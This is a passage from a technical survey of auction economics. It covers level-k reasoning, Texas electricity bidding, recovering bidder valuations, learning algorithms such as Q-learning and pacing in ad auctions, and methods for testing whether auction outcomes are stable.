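Suppose four bidders compete in a second-price auction, and each has an estimate equally likely to fall anywhere within 12 of the item's true value. With an estimate of 100, an equilibrium bidder bids 94 and a fully cursed bidder bids 100. A level-1 bidder who expects random bids also bids 100, because random bids reveal nothing about the item's value. A level-2 bidder expects rivals to bid their full estimates, so it treats winning as worse news about the item's value than an equilibrium bidder does, and bids 92.

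When bidders know their own valuations, they learn nothing new about the item from winning, so cursed equilibrium is the same as ordinary equilibrium. It therefore can't explain overbidding in those auctions.

### Testing the models in the laboratory

*Level-k Auctions* (Crawford and Iriberri, 2007) compares these models using data from four experiments. It uses only the first five bids of inexperienced bidders, who had had little chance to learn from earlier auctions. Its level-k model classifies each person as a level 0, level 1, level 2 or equilibrium bidder, and allows for mistakes. Level-0 bidders can either bid at random or bid their own estimate of the item's value.

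| Auction | People | Share at level 1, expecting random bids | Alternative model | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, uncertain value | 51 | 59% | Cursed equilibrium | Cursed equilibrium |
| Second-price, uncertain value | 28 | 21% | Cursed equilibrium | Level-k |
| Second-price, value is the sum of two signals | 23 | 65% | Cursed equilibrium | Level-k |
| First-price, known valuations | 40 | 65% | Quantal response | Level-k |

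The similar shares in three of the experiments are encouraging, since a model that merely fitted noise would probably give less stable results. In the second experiment, however, the model classifies 32 per cent of people as level-2 bidders who bid above their own estimates because they expect rivals to bid very cautiously. Crawford and Iriberri doubt this, and suspect that these people thought high bids would cost them little because they would not have to pay their own bid. A level-k model can therefore classify people as holding an elaborate belief about rivals when they have misunderstood the rules.

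A model of imperfect reasoning about rivals can also describe the winner's curse without explaining it. Crawford and Iriberri cite an experiment by Charness and Levin in which people faced the same problem with no human rivals and still suffered the curse. The participants had trouble working out what an outcome implied, which has nothing to do with beliefs about how others reason.

The evidence from auctions with known valuations is weaker than the table suggests. Valuations in that experiment were equally likely to be 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 11 in one version and 0, 3, 5, 7, 9 or 12 in the other. A level-1 bidder who expects random bids intends to bid the equilibrium amount at every valuation except 12. The simplest version of the level-k model classifies 99 per cent of people as this type, yet it fits much better than quantal response. Its advantage must therefore come mostly from which mistakes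 it assumes cost bidders little. Crawford and Iriberri's quantal response model also omits risk aversion and the pleasure of winning, both of which the researchers who ran the experiment had used to explain the bids.

In *Going... going... wrong*, Rasooly (2022) designed auctions in which level-k and equilibrium predictions are far apart. One is an all-pay auction, where losers pay their bids too. Suppose two bidders have whole-number valuations from 0 to 15, and a level-1 bidder expects its rival to bid each of these numbers with equal probability. Raising its bid by 1 costs 1 for certain and increases its chance of winning by 1/16, which is worth at most 15/16. It therefore bids 0 whatever its valuation. Level-2 bidders bid at most 1 and level-3 bidders at most 2, whereas equilibrium bids rise to about half the highest valuation.

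People bid far more than levels 1 to 3 predict, and equilibrium predicted their bids clearly better. When Rasooly allowed any level, the best-fitting level was typically between 30 and 35, which is too high to represent limited reasoning. These levels also had almost no relation to the same people's levels in another game known to encourage level-k reasoning, and people rarely mentioned their rivals' reasoning when explaining their bids. For auctions with known valuations, this is much stronger evidence against level-k than the earlier experiment is for it.

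### Electricity auctions in Texas

Firms might reason differently from students, but to check this, an analyst usually needs to know the firms' valuations or costs. In *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019) study power plants, whose running costs they can calculate from fuel prices and engineering data.

Texas used an hourly auction to match electricity supply to demand at short notice. Each firm stated how much power it would supply at each price, and all sales took place at the price where supply met demand. Most electricity was already under contract, and the auction accounted for only 2 to 5 per cent of the total. The study covers 99 auctions in 2002 and early 2003 and 12 firms with 66 per cent of the state's generating capacity.

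A firm gains from a higher price only on power it has not already sold under contract. Its best offer satisfies

price − marginal cost = (quantity supplied − quantity under contract) / (sales lost per $1 rise in price).

Suppose a firm supplies 300 megawatts beyond its contracts. If it expects to lose 50 megawatts of sales for each $1 increase in its price, it should charge $6 above cost. If it wrongly believes that rivals will barely respond and that it would lose only 10 megawatts, it charges $30 above cost. A plant that is cheap to run may then stand idle while a more expensive one runs.

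Hortaçsu and colleagues use a cognitive hierarchy in which a level-0 firm supplies only what it needs to meet its contracts, whatever the price. A level-1 firm expects the other 11 firms to do the same, so it thinks it has a lot of influence over the price and charges a high mark-up. Higher-level firms expect more competition and offer more electricity at lower prices. The researchers calculate each firm's bids at every level from 0 to 20 and find the relationship between firm size and average level that best matches the actual bids. Firms in the model do not look ahead, since each treats its contracts as given and considers one auction at a time.

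Larger firms are at higher levels. The smallest firm has about a 50 per cent chance of being level 0, 35 per cent of level 1 and 10 per cent of level 2, while the largest firms bid roughly as an equilibrium model would predict. Firms whose trading staff had degrees in economics, business or finance also seem to be at higher levels. Including this variable in the model reduces the estimated effect of size by almost four-fifths, but twelve firms are too few to separate the two influences reliably.

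The smaller firms made expensive bidding mistakes, and only the largest firm earned more than half of the profit available to it. The grid operator published the combined bids after two days, and every other firm could have earned more by making the best reply to its rivals' bids from three days earlier. Quantal response explains this poorly because it implies that firms choose profitable bids more often than unprofitable ones, whereas the small firms consistently chose unprofitable ones.

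A two-month shutdown at a nuclear plant provides a test that does not depend on the model. With less competing power available, every firm had a reason to charge more for extra supply. The three largest firms changed their bids accordingly, but the three smallest did not, even though they responded to changes in their own costs. Hortaçsu and colleagues re-estimated the model without the shutdown and used it to predict profits during those two months. It explained 56 per cent of the variation in profits, compared with 25 per cent for a model in which every firm makes the best reply to rivals' actual bids.

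This is good evidence that small firms ignored their rivals, but weaker evidence that firms differ in how many steps they reason. Hortaçsu and colleagues chose their level-0 rule partly because some firms bid almost exactly that way, which helps the model fit. In interviews, staff at smaller firms said they had little time for this auction, so a low level may mean that nobody was paying attention. Pakes (2017), discussing an early draft, noted that the study had to rely on detailed, untested assumptions, but considered it a constructive start.

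The estimates suggest that raising the six smallest firms' bidding to the level of the median firm would lower the cost of producing electricity by 7 per cent in auctions that called for extra power and by 18 per cent in those that called for less. Most of the saving would come from the small firms' own bids, even if rivals didn't notice the improvement.

A merger could have the same effect if the larger firm took over the bidding. In the simulations, merging the smallest and largest firms lowers costs by 3 to 6 per cent, even though it reduces competition. Merging the median firm with the largest raises costs by about 10 per cent, because the loss of competition outweighs the gain from better bidding. An equilibrium model would not show the benefit of the first merger, since it assumes that the small firm already bids well.

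### Recovering valuations without correct beliefs

Without cost data, the same bids can fit different combinations of beliefs and valuations. Two level-1 bidders with valuations distributed as in the first example bid between 0 and 1/2, and the share of bids below b is 4b². Equilibrium bidders would produce the same distribution of bids if their valuations had a distribution of the same shape but a maximum of 0.75. A bid of 0.30 therefore implies a valuation of 0.60 if the bidders are level-1 and 0.45 if they are playing the equilibrium.

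The standard formula for undoing a bidder's shading still works if the analyst replaces G and g, the actual distribution and density of a rival's bids, with H and h, the ones the bidder believes in:

v = b + H(b) / ((n − 1)h(b)).

A level-1 bidder in the example believes that H(b) = b and h(b) = 1, so its valuation is 2b. For a level-2 bidder, the analyst uses the distribution of level-1 bids. The same formula applies to any other biased belief if the analyst knows the bias.

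Changes in the number of bidders can help reveal a bidder's level of reasoning. When a third bidder joins the auction in the example, a level-1 bidder raises its bid by a third, from 1/2 to 2/3 of its valuation, while an equilibrium bidder raises its bid by only a fifth, from 2/3 to 4/5. As Hortaçsu and colleagues explain, Gillen (2010) uses such changes to estimate levels and valuations together, assuming that valuations stay the same as the number of bidders varies. An (2017) relaxes some of Gillen's assumptions but needs data with a particular structure. An treats the estimation as a measurement-error problem, with bids as imperfect measurements of a bidder's hidden level. Both methods recover valuations only if bidders reason in levels, which Rasooly's results make doubtful.

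Grundl and Zhu (2019), in *Robust Inference in First-Price Auctions*, assume only that people bid no more than their valuations and no less than a risk-neutral bidder's best reply to the actual distribution of bids. This lets them avoid choosing a model of beliefs. The valuation then lies between the bid and the standard estimate. In the earlier example with three firms, a bid of $12 gave a standard estimate of $19.50, so the valuation is between $12 and $19.50. With six firms, the range narrows to $12–$15.

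They checked these assumptions against the MBA students' bids that Bajari and Hortaçsu had used. Nobody bid more than their valuation. With three bidders, 92 per cent of bids were above the best reply, but with six bidders only 72 per cent were. The bounds on the distribution of valuations were correct despite these violations. The bounds also allow different people to use different strategies, unlike most methods that recover exact valuations.

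The bounds fail if bidders generally bid too little. If both bidders in the first example are level 1, a bidder with a valuation of 0.8 bids 0.4, and the upper bound is only 0.6. The bounds also fail if forward-looking bidders shade their bids because of later auctions.

Kasberger (2022), in *An Equilibrium Model of the First-Price Auction with Strategic Uncertainty*, assumes that bidders have correct but very limited information. They know the number of bidders, the average winning bid, and the lowest and highest possible bids, but not how likely each bid is to win. Many distributions of rivals' bids are consistent with these facts. For each bid it could make, a bidder can calculate the deviation gain under each distribution, which is the most it could have gained by bidding differently. It chooses the bid whose largest deviation gain is smallest.

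In a simplified example, a bidder with a valuation of 10 thinks its rival will bid either 4 or 8, and that it would win a tie. If it bids 8 and the rival bids 4, it pays 4 more than it needed to. If it bids 4 and the rival bids 8, it loses the auction and misses a gain of 2. A bidder that wants to keep its largest possible missed gain small therefore prefers 4 to 8, without having to decide how likely each case is.

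To recover valuations, the analyst calculates the lowest bid, the highest bid and the average winning bid, and works backwards through the bidding rule. Kasberger applied this method to highway contracts in California, estimating costs from auctions with certain numbers of bidders and using them to predict bids in auctions with other numbers of bidders. The predictions were at least as accurate as those of Bayes–Nash equilibrium. When all the bidders were small firms, the most accurate version was one in which they know the average bid instead of the average winning bid. These results support using the model to predict bids, but they can't confirm the recovered costs, which nobody observed.

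### Is overbidding just risk aversion?

Risk aversion also raises bids in first-price auctions. Suppose a bidder's satisfaction is the square root of its profit, and valuations are uniformly distributed. In equilibrium it bids (n − 1)/(n − ½) of its valuation, which is 80 per cent with three bidders and 91 per cent with six. The MBA students bid roughly 81 and 87 per cent. Risk-neutral equilibrium and level-k both predict 67 and 83 per cent, so level-k reasoning does not explain these students' overbidding.

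Risk aversion fits better, but not perfectly. To match the bids in the larger auctions, the students would have to be only about half as risk-averse as they seemed in the smaller ones. People also overbid in second-price auctions with known valuations, where bidding one's valuation is best regardless of risk aversion. Crawford and Iriberri describe another experiment, by Dorsey and Razzolini, in which people chose between lotteries with the same payoffs as bids in an auction. The participants overbid in the lotteries, but less than in the auctions. Risk aversion could explain the overbidding in the lotteries, but not the extra overbidding in the auctions. Grundl and Zhu report that economists have argued about the cause of overbidding since the 1980s without agreeing on a single one, and think that several probably contribute.

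These explanations have different implications for a seller. In the first example, a second-price auction raises 0.53 on average whether bidders are level 1, risk-averse or in a risk-neutral equilibrium, since they all bid their valuations. A first-price auction raises 0.40 from level-1 bidders and 0.64 from risk-averse bidders with the square-root preferences above. The seller should therefore choose a second-price auction for level-1 bidders and a first-price auction for risk-averse bidders.

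## Modelling bidders who learn from past auctions

A bidder that takes part in thousands of auctions can see which bids have been profitable and make those more often, without a theory of how its rivals think. Learning models suit online advertising in particular, where software bids within milliseconds and often can't identify the other bidders. Learners often but not always end up making equilibrium bids, and a bidder who looks further ahead can exploit them.

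### Four learning rules

The simplest learning rule uses only the result of the last auction. A bidder that lost at a price it would have been willing to pay bids a little more next time, and one that won by a wide margin bids a little less.

Another rule is to make whichever bid would have earned the most against all the rival bids seen so far. This is known as fictitious play or "follow the leader".

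A reinforcement learner keeps an estimate of what each bid earns. It usually makes the bid with the highest estimate, occasionally tries another, and updates the estimate only for the bid it has just made.

The no-regret learner described earlier makes its average regret shrink towards zero, whatever the rivals do. Regret is the difference between what a bidder earned and what the best fixed bid would have earned against the same rival bids. One no-regret rule, multiplicative weights, makes each bid with a probability proportional to

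exp(ε × total payoff that bid would have earned so far),

where ε controls how strongly the bidder favours bids that did well. The formula resembles quantal response, with past payoffs in place of expected ones.

Suppose a bidder values each item at 10 and can bid 2, 4, 6 or 8 in a series of first-price auctions. It sees the highest rival bid after each auction. It bids 8 in the first auction and then follows the leader, which means it chooses the bid that would have earned the most in total over all past auctions.

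| Auction | Highest rival bid | Learner's bid | Learner's payoff | Total that bids of 2, 4, 6 and 8 would have earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 0, 6, 4, 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0, 6, 8, 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 0, 6, 12, 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 0, 12, 16, 8 |

The learner earns 10, while a constant bid of 6 would have earned 16, so its regret is 6, or 1.5 per auction. Using multiplicative weights with ε = 0.25, the learner would have chosen its third bid at random, bidding 6 with probability 47 per cent and 4 with probability 29 per cent.

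A reinforcement learner who made the same first two bids would know only that bidding 8 had earned 2 and bidding 4 had earned nothing, and would have no information about bidding 6. Bidders therefore learn faster when the auctioneer tells them more. Wang and Jiang (2026), in *Adaptive Bidding Policies for First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints under Non-stationarity*, summarise earlier results for rival bids drawn from a fixed distribution. Over T auctions, the lowest achievable regret grows roughly as T^(2/3) if bidders learn only whether they won, and as the square root of T if they also see the winning bid. For a million auctions, ignoring constants, regret would be 10,000 in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

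### Adapting to the past without looking ahead

A learner can still be myopic, because regret usually counts only the payoff from each auction and treats rivals' bids as fixed. If the fish processor judges each bid by that day's profit, it will learn over a hundred days which bid maximises daily profit, but it will still ignore the 3 it gives up tomorrow by filling its freezer today.

A learner can come to bid like a forward-looking bidder if it tracks its payoffs over more than one auction. Suppose the earlier sale of two items to three bidders is repeated every week, and a learner with myopic rivals records its total payoff from both auctions. It will learn that bidding zero in the first auction earns it the most, without ever forecasting the second. A modeller therefore has to specify which payoffs the learner counts, as well as the learning rule.

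Q-learning, a popular form of reinforcement learning, seems to look ahead because its formula includes future payoffs. After each auction, the algorithm updates the estimate for the bid it made:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (payoff + γ × highest current estimate),

where α is the speed of learning and γ is the weight on the future. In the simplest version, which keeps no record of past bids, the future term is the same whatever the algorithm has just bid. Once the estimates settle, the future term adds the same amount to each of them and so doesn't affect their ranking. It can matter before then, because the algorithm updates different estimates at different times.

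### Learning when valuations stay the same

Suppose each bidder has the same valuation in every auction. In the equilibrium of a first-price auction, the bidder with the highest valuation wins and pays roughly the second-highest valuation. No-regret learning alone does not guarantee this outcome. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, give an example in which two bidders value an item at 1 and always bid the same amount as each other, rotating among 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73. Each earns 0.271 on average. A fixed bid just above 0.46 would win two auctions in four and earn 0.27 on average, and no other fixed bid would do better, so neither bidder has any regret. The seller earns an average of only 0.46, compared with nearly 1 in equilibrium.

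Two algorithms would need a prearranged script to bid like this, so Kolumbus and Nisan study "mean-based" algorithms, such as multiplicative weights, which rarely make a bid whose average past payoff is clearly below that of another bid. They prove that if two mean-based no-regret learners settle into a stable pattern in a first-price auction, the bidder with the higher valuation almost always wins and pays about the lower valuation.

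*Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2021) shows that whether bidders using these algorithms reach equilibrium depends on how many of them share the highest valuation. Suppose three bidders value the item at 10 and bid in whole numbers. A bid of 0 earns at most 3.33 on average, from a three-way tie, while a bid of 1 earns 9 if the others bid 0, so everyone learns to avoid 0. They then learn to avoid 1 for the same reason, and so on until everyone bids 9.

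With only two such bidders, the argument stops one step earlier. If both bid 8, each earns 1 on average, and raising the bid to 9 also earns 1. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to bid 8, and another for both to bid 9. Deng and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the bidders play an equilibrium in almost every auction but may never settle on one of the two.

When only one bidder has the highest valuation, the bidders may not reach equilibrium. Equilibrium requires the bidder with the second-highest valuation to keep bidding close to that valuation, although it earns nothing by doing so. The proof of this result uses follow the leader, which is not a no-regret rule.

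Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin (2026), in *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions*, derive a lower bound on long-run average revenue that holds however many bidders share the highest valuation. Their bidders use online gradient ascent, shifting probability towards bids that would earn more against rivals' current strategies. If the two bidders with the highest valuations do this, average revenue in the long run is at least the second-highest valuation minus two bid increments. The other bidders can do anything except bid above their valuations. The bound applies only to average revenue, so individual bids may keep changing.

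Kolumbus and Nisan prove that two learners using multiplicative weights don't both learn to bid their valuations in a second-price auction if those valuations differ, even though bidding one's valuation is best whatever the rival does. In a simulation with valuations of 1 and 0.5, the stronger bidder learns to bid above 0.5. The weaker bidder then earns nothing from any bid up to its valuation, so it has no reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.1. Its bids remain spread out, and the winner pays about 0.27 on average. An analyst who treated the losing bids as valuations would estimate the weaker bidder's valuation at about half its true level.

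### Learning when valuations vary

When bidders draw a new valuation for each auction, they have to learn a rule that gives a bid for every valuation. *On the Convergence of Learning Algorithms in Bayesian Auction Games* (Bichler, 2023) shows that the equilibrium of a second-price auction satisfies the Minty condition, a standard condition for convergence. It means roughly that learning steps never point away from equilibrium overall. The equilibrium of a first-price auction does not satisfy this condition, though learning algorithms usually find that equilibrium in simulations.

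Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games*, have now proved that bidders reach equilibrium in first-price auctions if they all use the same bidding rule and update it together. For two bidders with valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1, each update is

new bid = old bid + h × [(v − old bid)/s − v],

where h is the step size and s is the rate at which bids rise with valuations. The first term in the brackets is the gain from winning more often, and the second is the cost of paying more when the bidder would have won anyway. If everyone starts by bidding 80 per cent of their valuations and h is 0.1, the next three updates lower this to 73, 66 and 61 per cent. The two terms balance at 50 per cent, the equilibrium bid.

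Convergence is much slower with more bidders. The largest error shrinks exponentially with two bidders, but only in proportion to 1/t with three and 1/√t with four, where t measures learning time. Bidders with low valuations almost never win against several rivals, so they learn little from their payoffs about how to bid.

The shared bidding rule is a strong assumption, since real advertisers use different software and start from different bids. Bichler and colleagues leave independent learning as an open question. *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (2026) approaches this question by defining an equilibrium concept that narrows down the possible long-run outcomes of gradient learning further than earlier ones do.

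### Algorithms that settle on low prices

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) found a case in which learners stay far from equilibrium. Two Q-learning algorithms valued every item at 1 and could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. After each auction, they learned only whether they had won and what they had earned. Over 1,000 runs of a million auctions each, revenue after bids had settled averaged 0.95 in second-price auctions but only 0.24 in first-price auctions.

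The algorithms could not have threatened to punish each other, because they kept no record of past bids. Banchio and Skrzypacz trace the low prices to outdated estimates. Suppose both algorithms bid 0.3, so each earns 0.35 on average. One tries 0.4, wins every time and earns 0.6. The other starts losing, experiments, and eventually bids 0.4 too. Each now earns 0.3 on average, but the first algorithm's estimate for a bid of 0.3 still reflects the 0.35 it earned earlier. The first algorithm therefore goes back to bidding 0.3, and the other follows.

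In a first-price auction, a winning algorithm also gains by lowering its bid to just above its rival's. In a second-price auction, its own bid doesn't affect what it pays, so it gains nothing by lowering a high bid. To test this explanation, Banchio and Skrzypacz made the algorithms try low bids more often, and prices then stayed below equilibrium in both formats. They also showed that the seller has a simple remedy, which is to tell bidders the lowest bid that would have won. Bidders can then update the estimates for all their possible bids, and first-price revenue rises almost to the equilibrium level. Google began providing this information when it switched to first-price auctions in 2019.

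Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2023), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, reproduced the low prices but found that they depend on the algorithm's settings. Banchio and Skrzypacz had encouraged experimentation by setting every initial estimate higher than any bid could earn. With initial estimates of zero and a constant rate of experimentation, the algorithms reached equilibrium. Lowering the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.25 also brought prices close to equilibrium. Prices also rose when the two algorithms had different settings.

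Most pairings of different algorithms also reached equilibrium. Three no-regret learners whose valuations varied did too, although Bichler and colleagues ran that simulation for ten million auctions. Low prices therefore look like a special case, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

Bichler and colleagues show that if advertisers maximise profit per dollar spent instead of total profit, a first-price auction brings in less revenue than a second-price auction, even in equilibrium. Low revenue in a real first-price auction therefore need not mean that bidders have failed to reach equilibrium.

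*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) adapts Banchio and Skrzypacz's test to language models. Two models repeatedly bid for an item that both value equally, and after each auction they learn the lowest bid that would have won. In a single auction, both bidding their full valuation is an equilibrium, so the gap between their bids and the valuation measures how far they are from it. Q-learners given this feedback bid competitively, so if the language models bid low, the outdated estimates that Banchio and Skrzypacz describe would be a less convincing explanation.

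### Algorithms that manage a budget

Most large advertising platforms use pacing algorithms, which spread a fixed budget over a campaign. These algorithms learn from past auctions and also look ahead. The one that Wang and Jiang propose chooses the bid x that maximises

(v − (1 + μ)x) × G(x),

where G(x) is the estimated chance of winning and μ is the extra value of keeping a dollar for later. The algorithm raises μ when it spends too fast and lowers it when it spends too slowly.

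Dividing the formula by 1 + μ gives the problem of a myopic bidder with a valuation of v/(1 + μ). If μ is 0.25, an advertiser who values an impression at 10 bids like a myopic bidder who values it at 8, and an analyst who assumes myopia will estimate the value at 8. The model assumes that rival bids come from a fixed distribution, so the algorithm's foresight covers its own future budget but not how rivals might react.

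Pacing algorithms can reverse conclusions drawn from other learning algorithms. Rawat (2023), in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, simulated several types of algorithm while varying their settings and the auction rules. With Q-learning and constant valuations, the choice between first-price and second-price auctions made almost no difference to revenue on average. Second-price auctions earned more with contextual bandits, learning algorithms that also use information about each auction, but first-price auctions earned more with pacing algorithms.

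In Rawat's simulations, the number of bidders affected revenue more than the details of the learning algorithm. With pacing, the tightness of budgets had the largest effect. In models of advertising auctions, whether bidders have budgets therefore probably matters more than the exact learning rule.

### Inferring valuations from learners

The standard methods for recovering valuations assume that bidders have already found their best bids. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos assume only that bidders have little regret. They apply this assumption to search advertising, where advertisers bid for each click and a valuation is what a click is worth to the advertiser.

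Suppose an advertiser changed its bids throughout a week and received 100 clicks for $200. From the auction records, the analyst can calculate what any constant bid would have achieved. Let v be the value of a click and R the advertiser's total regret in dollars. Then every alternative bid must satisfy

v × (extra clicks) ≤ extra cost + R.

Three alternatives give the following limits:

| Constant bid | Clicks | Cost | Implication |
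|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 | $130 | v ≥ 3.50 − R/20 |
| Medium | 110 | $230 | v ≤ 3.00 + R/10 |
| High | 120 | $290 | v ≤ 4.50 + R/20 |

No valuation fits all three if regret is zero. The smallest regret that works is $3.33, which implies a click is worth $3.33. If the advertiser's regret was $10, a click could be worth anything from $3 to $4. The method therefore produces a set of possible pairs of valuation and regret. To get a single estimate, Nekipelov and colleagues choose the pair with the smallest regret relative to what the best constant bid would have earned. In this example, that relative regret is about 2.4 per cent.

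Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to one week of bids from nine advertisers on Bing who changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour. Advertisers typically bid about 60 per cent of their estimated valuations. For roughly 30 per cent of an advertiser's listings, the smallest possible regret was almost zero or negative. Negative regret means that the advertiser did better by changing its bids than it could have with any constant bid. For the other listings, relative regret was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40 per cent. They suggest that half of the listings had reached a stable state, but their results seem to support a figure closer to 30 per cent.

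Advertisers with more regret also seemed to shade their bids slightly more, possibly because they were still experimenting with low bids. But the point estimates are least reliable for these listings, because many different valuations could explain the bids of an advertiser who makes large mistakes.

The method also assumes that an advertiser's value per click stays constant during the week and that advertisers care only about the payoff from current auctions. An advertiser that saves money for later will appear to value clicks less than it does, as in the pacing example. Low regret is therefore evidence that an advertiser has adapted well to recent auctions, but not that it is myopic.

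### Exploiting a learner

A forward-looking seller can take advantage of a buyer who relies on past averages. Suppose a buyer's valuation is equally likely to be 4 or 10 in each of 800 sales. The buyer must decide whether to take part before learning the price. For each valuation, it takes part as long as doing so would have been profitable on average in the past.

The seller gives away the first 400 items and then charges 20. When the buyer's valuation is 10, it keeps buying until the end, because the losses take 400 sales to cancel the earlier gains. When its valuation is 4, it stops after 100 sales at the high price. The seller earns about 100 × 20 + 150 × 20 = 5,000, compared with 4,000 from the best constant price of 10.

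The buyer's total payoff is zero. Its regret is also zero, because always taking part at a given valuation would have earned nothing or made a loss. A forward-looking buyer who suspected a trap could have taken the free items and left with a payoff of 2,800.

Ahunbay and colleagues report that Braverman and co-authors showed sellers can manipulate mean-based learners. Gradient ascent is not mean-based, and Ahunbay and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether sellers can manipulate bidders who use it in the same setting. The convergence results described earlier do not rule this out, because they assume that the auction rules stay fixed.

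A bidder can also gain by misreporting its valuation to its own bidding software. In a second-price example by Kolumbus and Nisan, a user with a valuation of 0.4 faces a rival with a valuation of 0.5. If the user reports its true valuation to its algorithm, it always loses the auction. If it reports a valuation of 1, the algorithm learns to win every auction at an average price of about 0.27, and the user gains about 0.13 per auction on average. A user who bid 1 in an ordinary second-price auction against a truthful rival would pay 0.5 and lose 0.1.

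Kolumbus and Nisan find that users have no incentive to lie to their algorithms about their valuations in a first-price auction for a single item, if the algorithms are mean-based and settle into a stable pattern. Users do have an incentive to lie when a first-price auction sells two advertising slots. In simulations with two users who value clicks equally, one exaggerates its valuation as much as possible and the other somewhat understates its own. The seller then receives 11 per cent of the total value, compared with 31 per cent when both users report truthfully.

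## Testing whether an outcome is stable, using recovered valuations

A model with myopic bidders can reproduce an auction's prices and winners even if every bidder would have earned more by looking ahead. An analyst who has recovered the bidders' valuations can check for this by calculating how much each bidder could gain by looking ahead. If the gains are large, the analyst can work out what would happen if everyone did so. Calculating one bidder's gain at a time is manageable, but calculating the outcome when all of them look ahead is much harder. A more awkward problem is that the valuations often come from a model that already assumes myopia.

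### Four steps

Jalili Shani and colleagues suggest using their Canadian valuations to compute approximate equilibria or to evaluate the stability of the outcome, but do not set out a method. A reasonable one has four steps:

1. Turn the recovered valuations into a probability distribution for each bidder.
2. Shrink the auction until a computer can search it.
3. Fix the rivals' strategies and find each bidder's best alternative to bidding myopically.
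4. If the gains are large, compute an approximate Bayes–Nash equilibrium and compare its prices and allocation with the observed ones.

The first step is necessary because bidders don't know each other's valuations, so the model has to specify which valuations they consider likely. For highway contracts or online advertising, the analyst can estimate a distribution from many auctions. A single spectrum auction yields only one set of valuations per firm, so the analyst has to assume a distribution. One simple choice is to multiply each firm's recovered valuations by a random factor between, say, 0.8 and 1.2. This factor represents rivals' uncertainty about the firm, which may differ from the analyst's. The analyst may be able to infer from the bids only that a licence is worth between 12 and 20 to a firm, while rivals who have competed with it for years may know the figure to within 1.

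Shrinking the auction involves more judgement. Canada's 2023 auction covered 172 areas and had 20 winning bidders. An analyst might merge areas where demand moved together, keep the few firms that competed until the end, let the smaller ones keep bidding myopically, and raise prices in larger steps to reduce the number of rounds. Running myopic bidders through both the full and reduced auctions is a useful check before going further. If the prices and winners differ much, the reduced auction is a poor substitute for the real one.

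A small auction can also look stable merely because it leaves out the profitable deviations. Bosshard, Bünz and colleagues (2018) call this the false precision problem in *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification*. In their extreme example, bidders can bid only zero, so bidding zero is a perfect equilibrium. The Canadian valuations carry a milder version of this risk. They cover only combinations of products and quantities that a bidder asked for, so the analyst cannot test deviations to other combinations.

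The third step does not require an equilibrium. As Thoma, Bosshard and Seuken (2023) point out in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions with Verification*, once the rivals' strategies are fixed, the remaining bidder faces an ordinary decision problem under uncertainty. Solving it gives the deviation gain.

### The test on two auctions

In the earlier example, two identical items are sold to three bidders in successive second-price auctions, with valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose each bidder is myopic and bids its valuation in both auctions.

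Both rivals have valuations below v with probability v². A bidder with valuation v then wins the first auction, pays 2v/3 on average and gains v/3. With probability 2v(1 − v), exactly one rival has a higher valuation. The bidder then loses the first auction, wins the second, and gains v/2 on average. Its expected payoff is

v² × v/3 + 2v(1 − v) × v/2 = v² − 2v³/3,

which averages 1/6 over all valuations.

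Now suppose this bidder alone looks ahead. As explained earlier, its best plan against myopic rivals is to bid 0 in the first auction and v in the second. The change matters only when both rivals have valuations below v. The bidder then lets the stronger rival take the first item and pays the weaker rival's valuation for the second, instead of paying the stronger rival's valuation for the first. These two valuations differ by v/3 on average, so the bidder gains

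v² × v/3 = v³/3.

The gain from deviating averages 1/12, half the myopic payoff of 1/6. A bidder with a valuation of 1 gains 1/3, which doubles its payoff. Myopic bidding is therefore not stable, and the analyst should go on to the fourth step. That step gives the equilibrium described earlier, which has the same winners but half the average price in the first auction. So some predictions of the myopic model can still be right when the gain from deviating is large.

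The example also shows why it matters whether a study reports the average or the largest deviation gain. The average here is 1/12, but the largest gain at any valuation is four times that. Bosshard, Thoma and their colleagues report the largest gain, whereas some of the other methods below use averages.

### Proving that nobody can gain much

An analyst can show that an outcome is unstable by finding one profitable deviation, but showing that it is stable requires ruling out all of them. A search cannot do this, because the best deviation it finds gives only a lower bound on the true gain. In the example, a bidder with a valuation of 1 who bids b in the first auction gains (1 − b³)/3. A search over only the bids 0.5 and 0.75 would put the gain at 0.29 instead of 0.33. A search limited to bids close to 1 would find almost no gain, so the outcome would look stable.

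Bosshard and colleagues showed how to calculate an upper bound on what a bidder could gain by changing its bid in a sealed-bid auction, including auctions with bids on packages. If a bidder who wants one item or package keeps its bid fixed, its expected payoff is its chance of winning times its valuation, minus its expected payment. Plotted against the valuation, this is a straight line. The best payoff available at each valuation is the highest of these lines, so it forms a curve that bends upwards. Between any two valuations, the curve lies on or below the straight line joining its values at those two points. If the strategy under test uses the same bid for a whole band of valuations, its payoff across the band is also a straight line. The gap between two straight lines is largest at one end, so the analyst needs to check only the ends of each band.

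Suppose a bidder in a first-price auction faces one rival who bids half its valuation, with valuations again uniform between 0 and 1. With valuation v, the bidder's highest expected payoff is v²/2. Now suppose it bids 0.3 whenever its valuation is between 0.6 and 0.7, which wins with probability 0.6. This bid is optimal at 0.6. At 0.7 it earns 0.240 in expectation, while the best bid earns 0.245, so the bidder can gain at most 0.005 by deviating anywhere in the band. Halving the band's width while keeping its lower end at 0.6 cuts this bound to a quarter.

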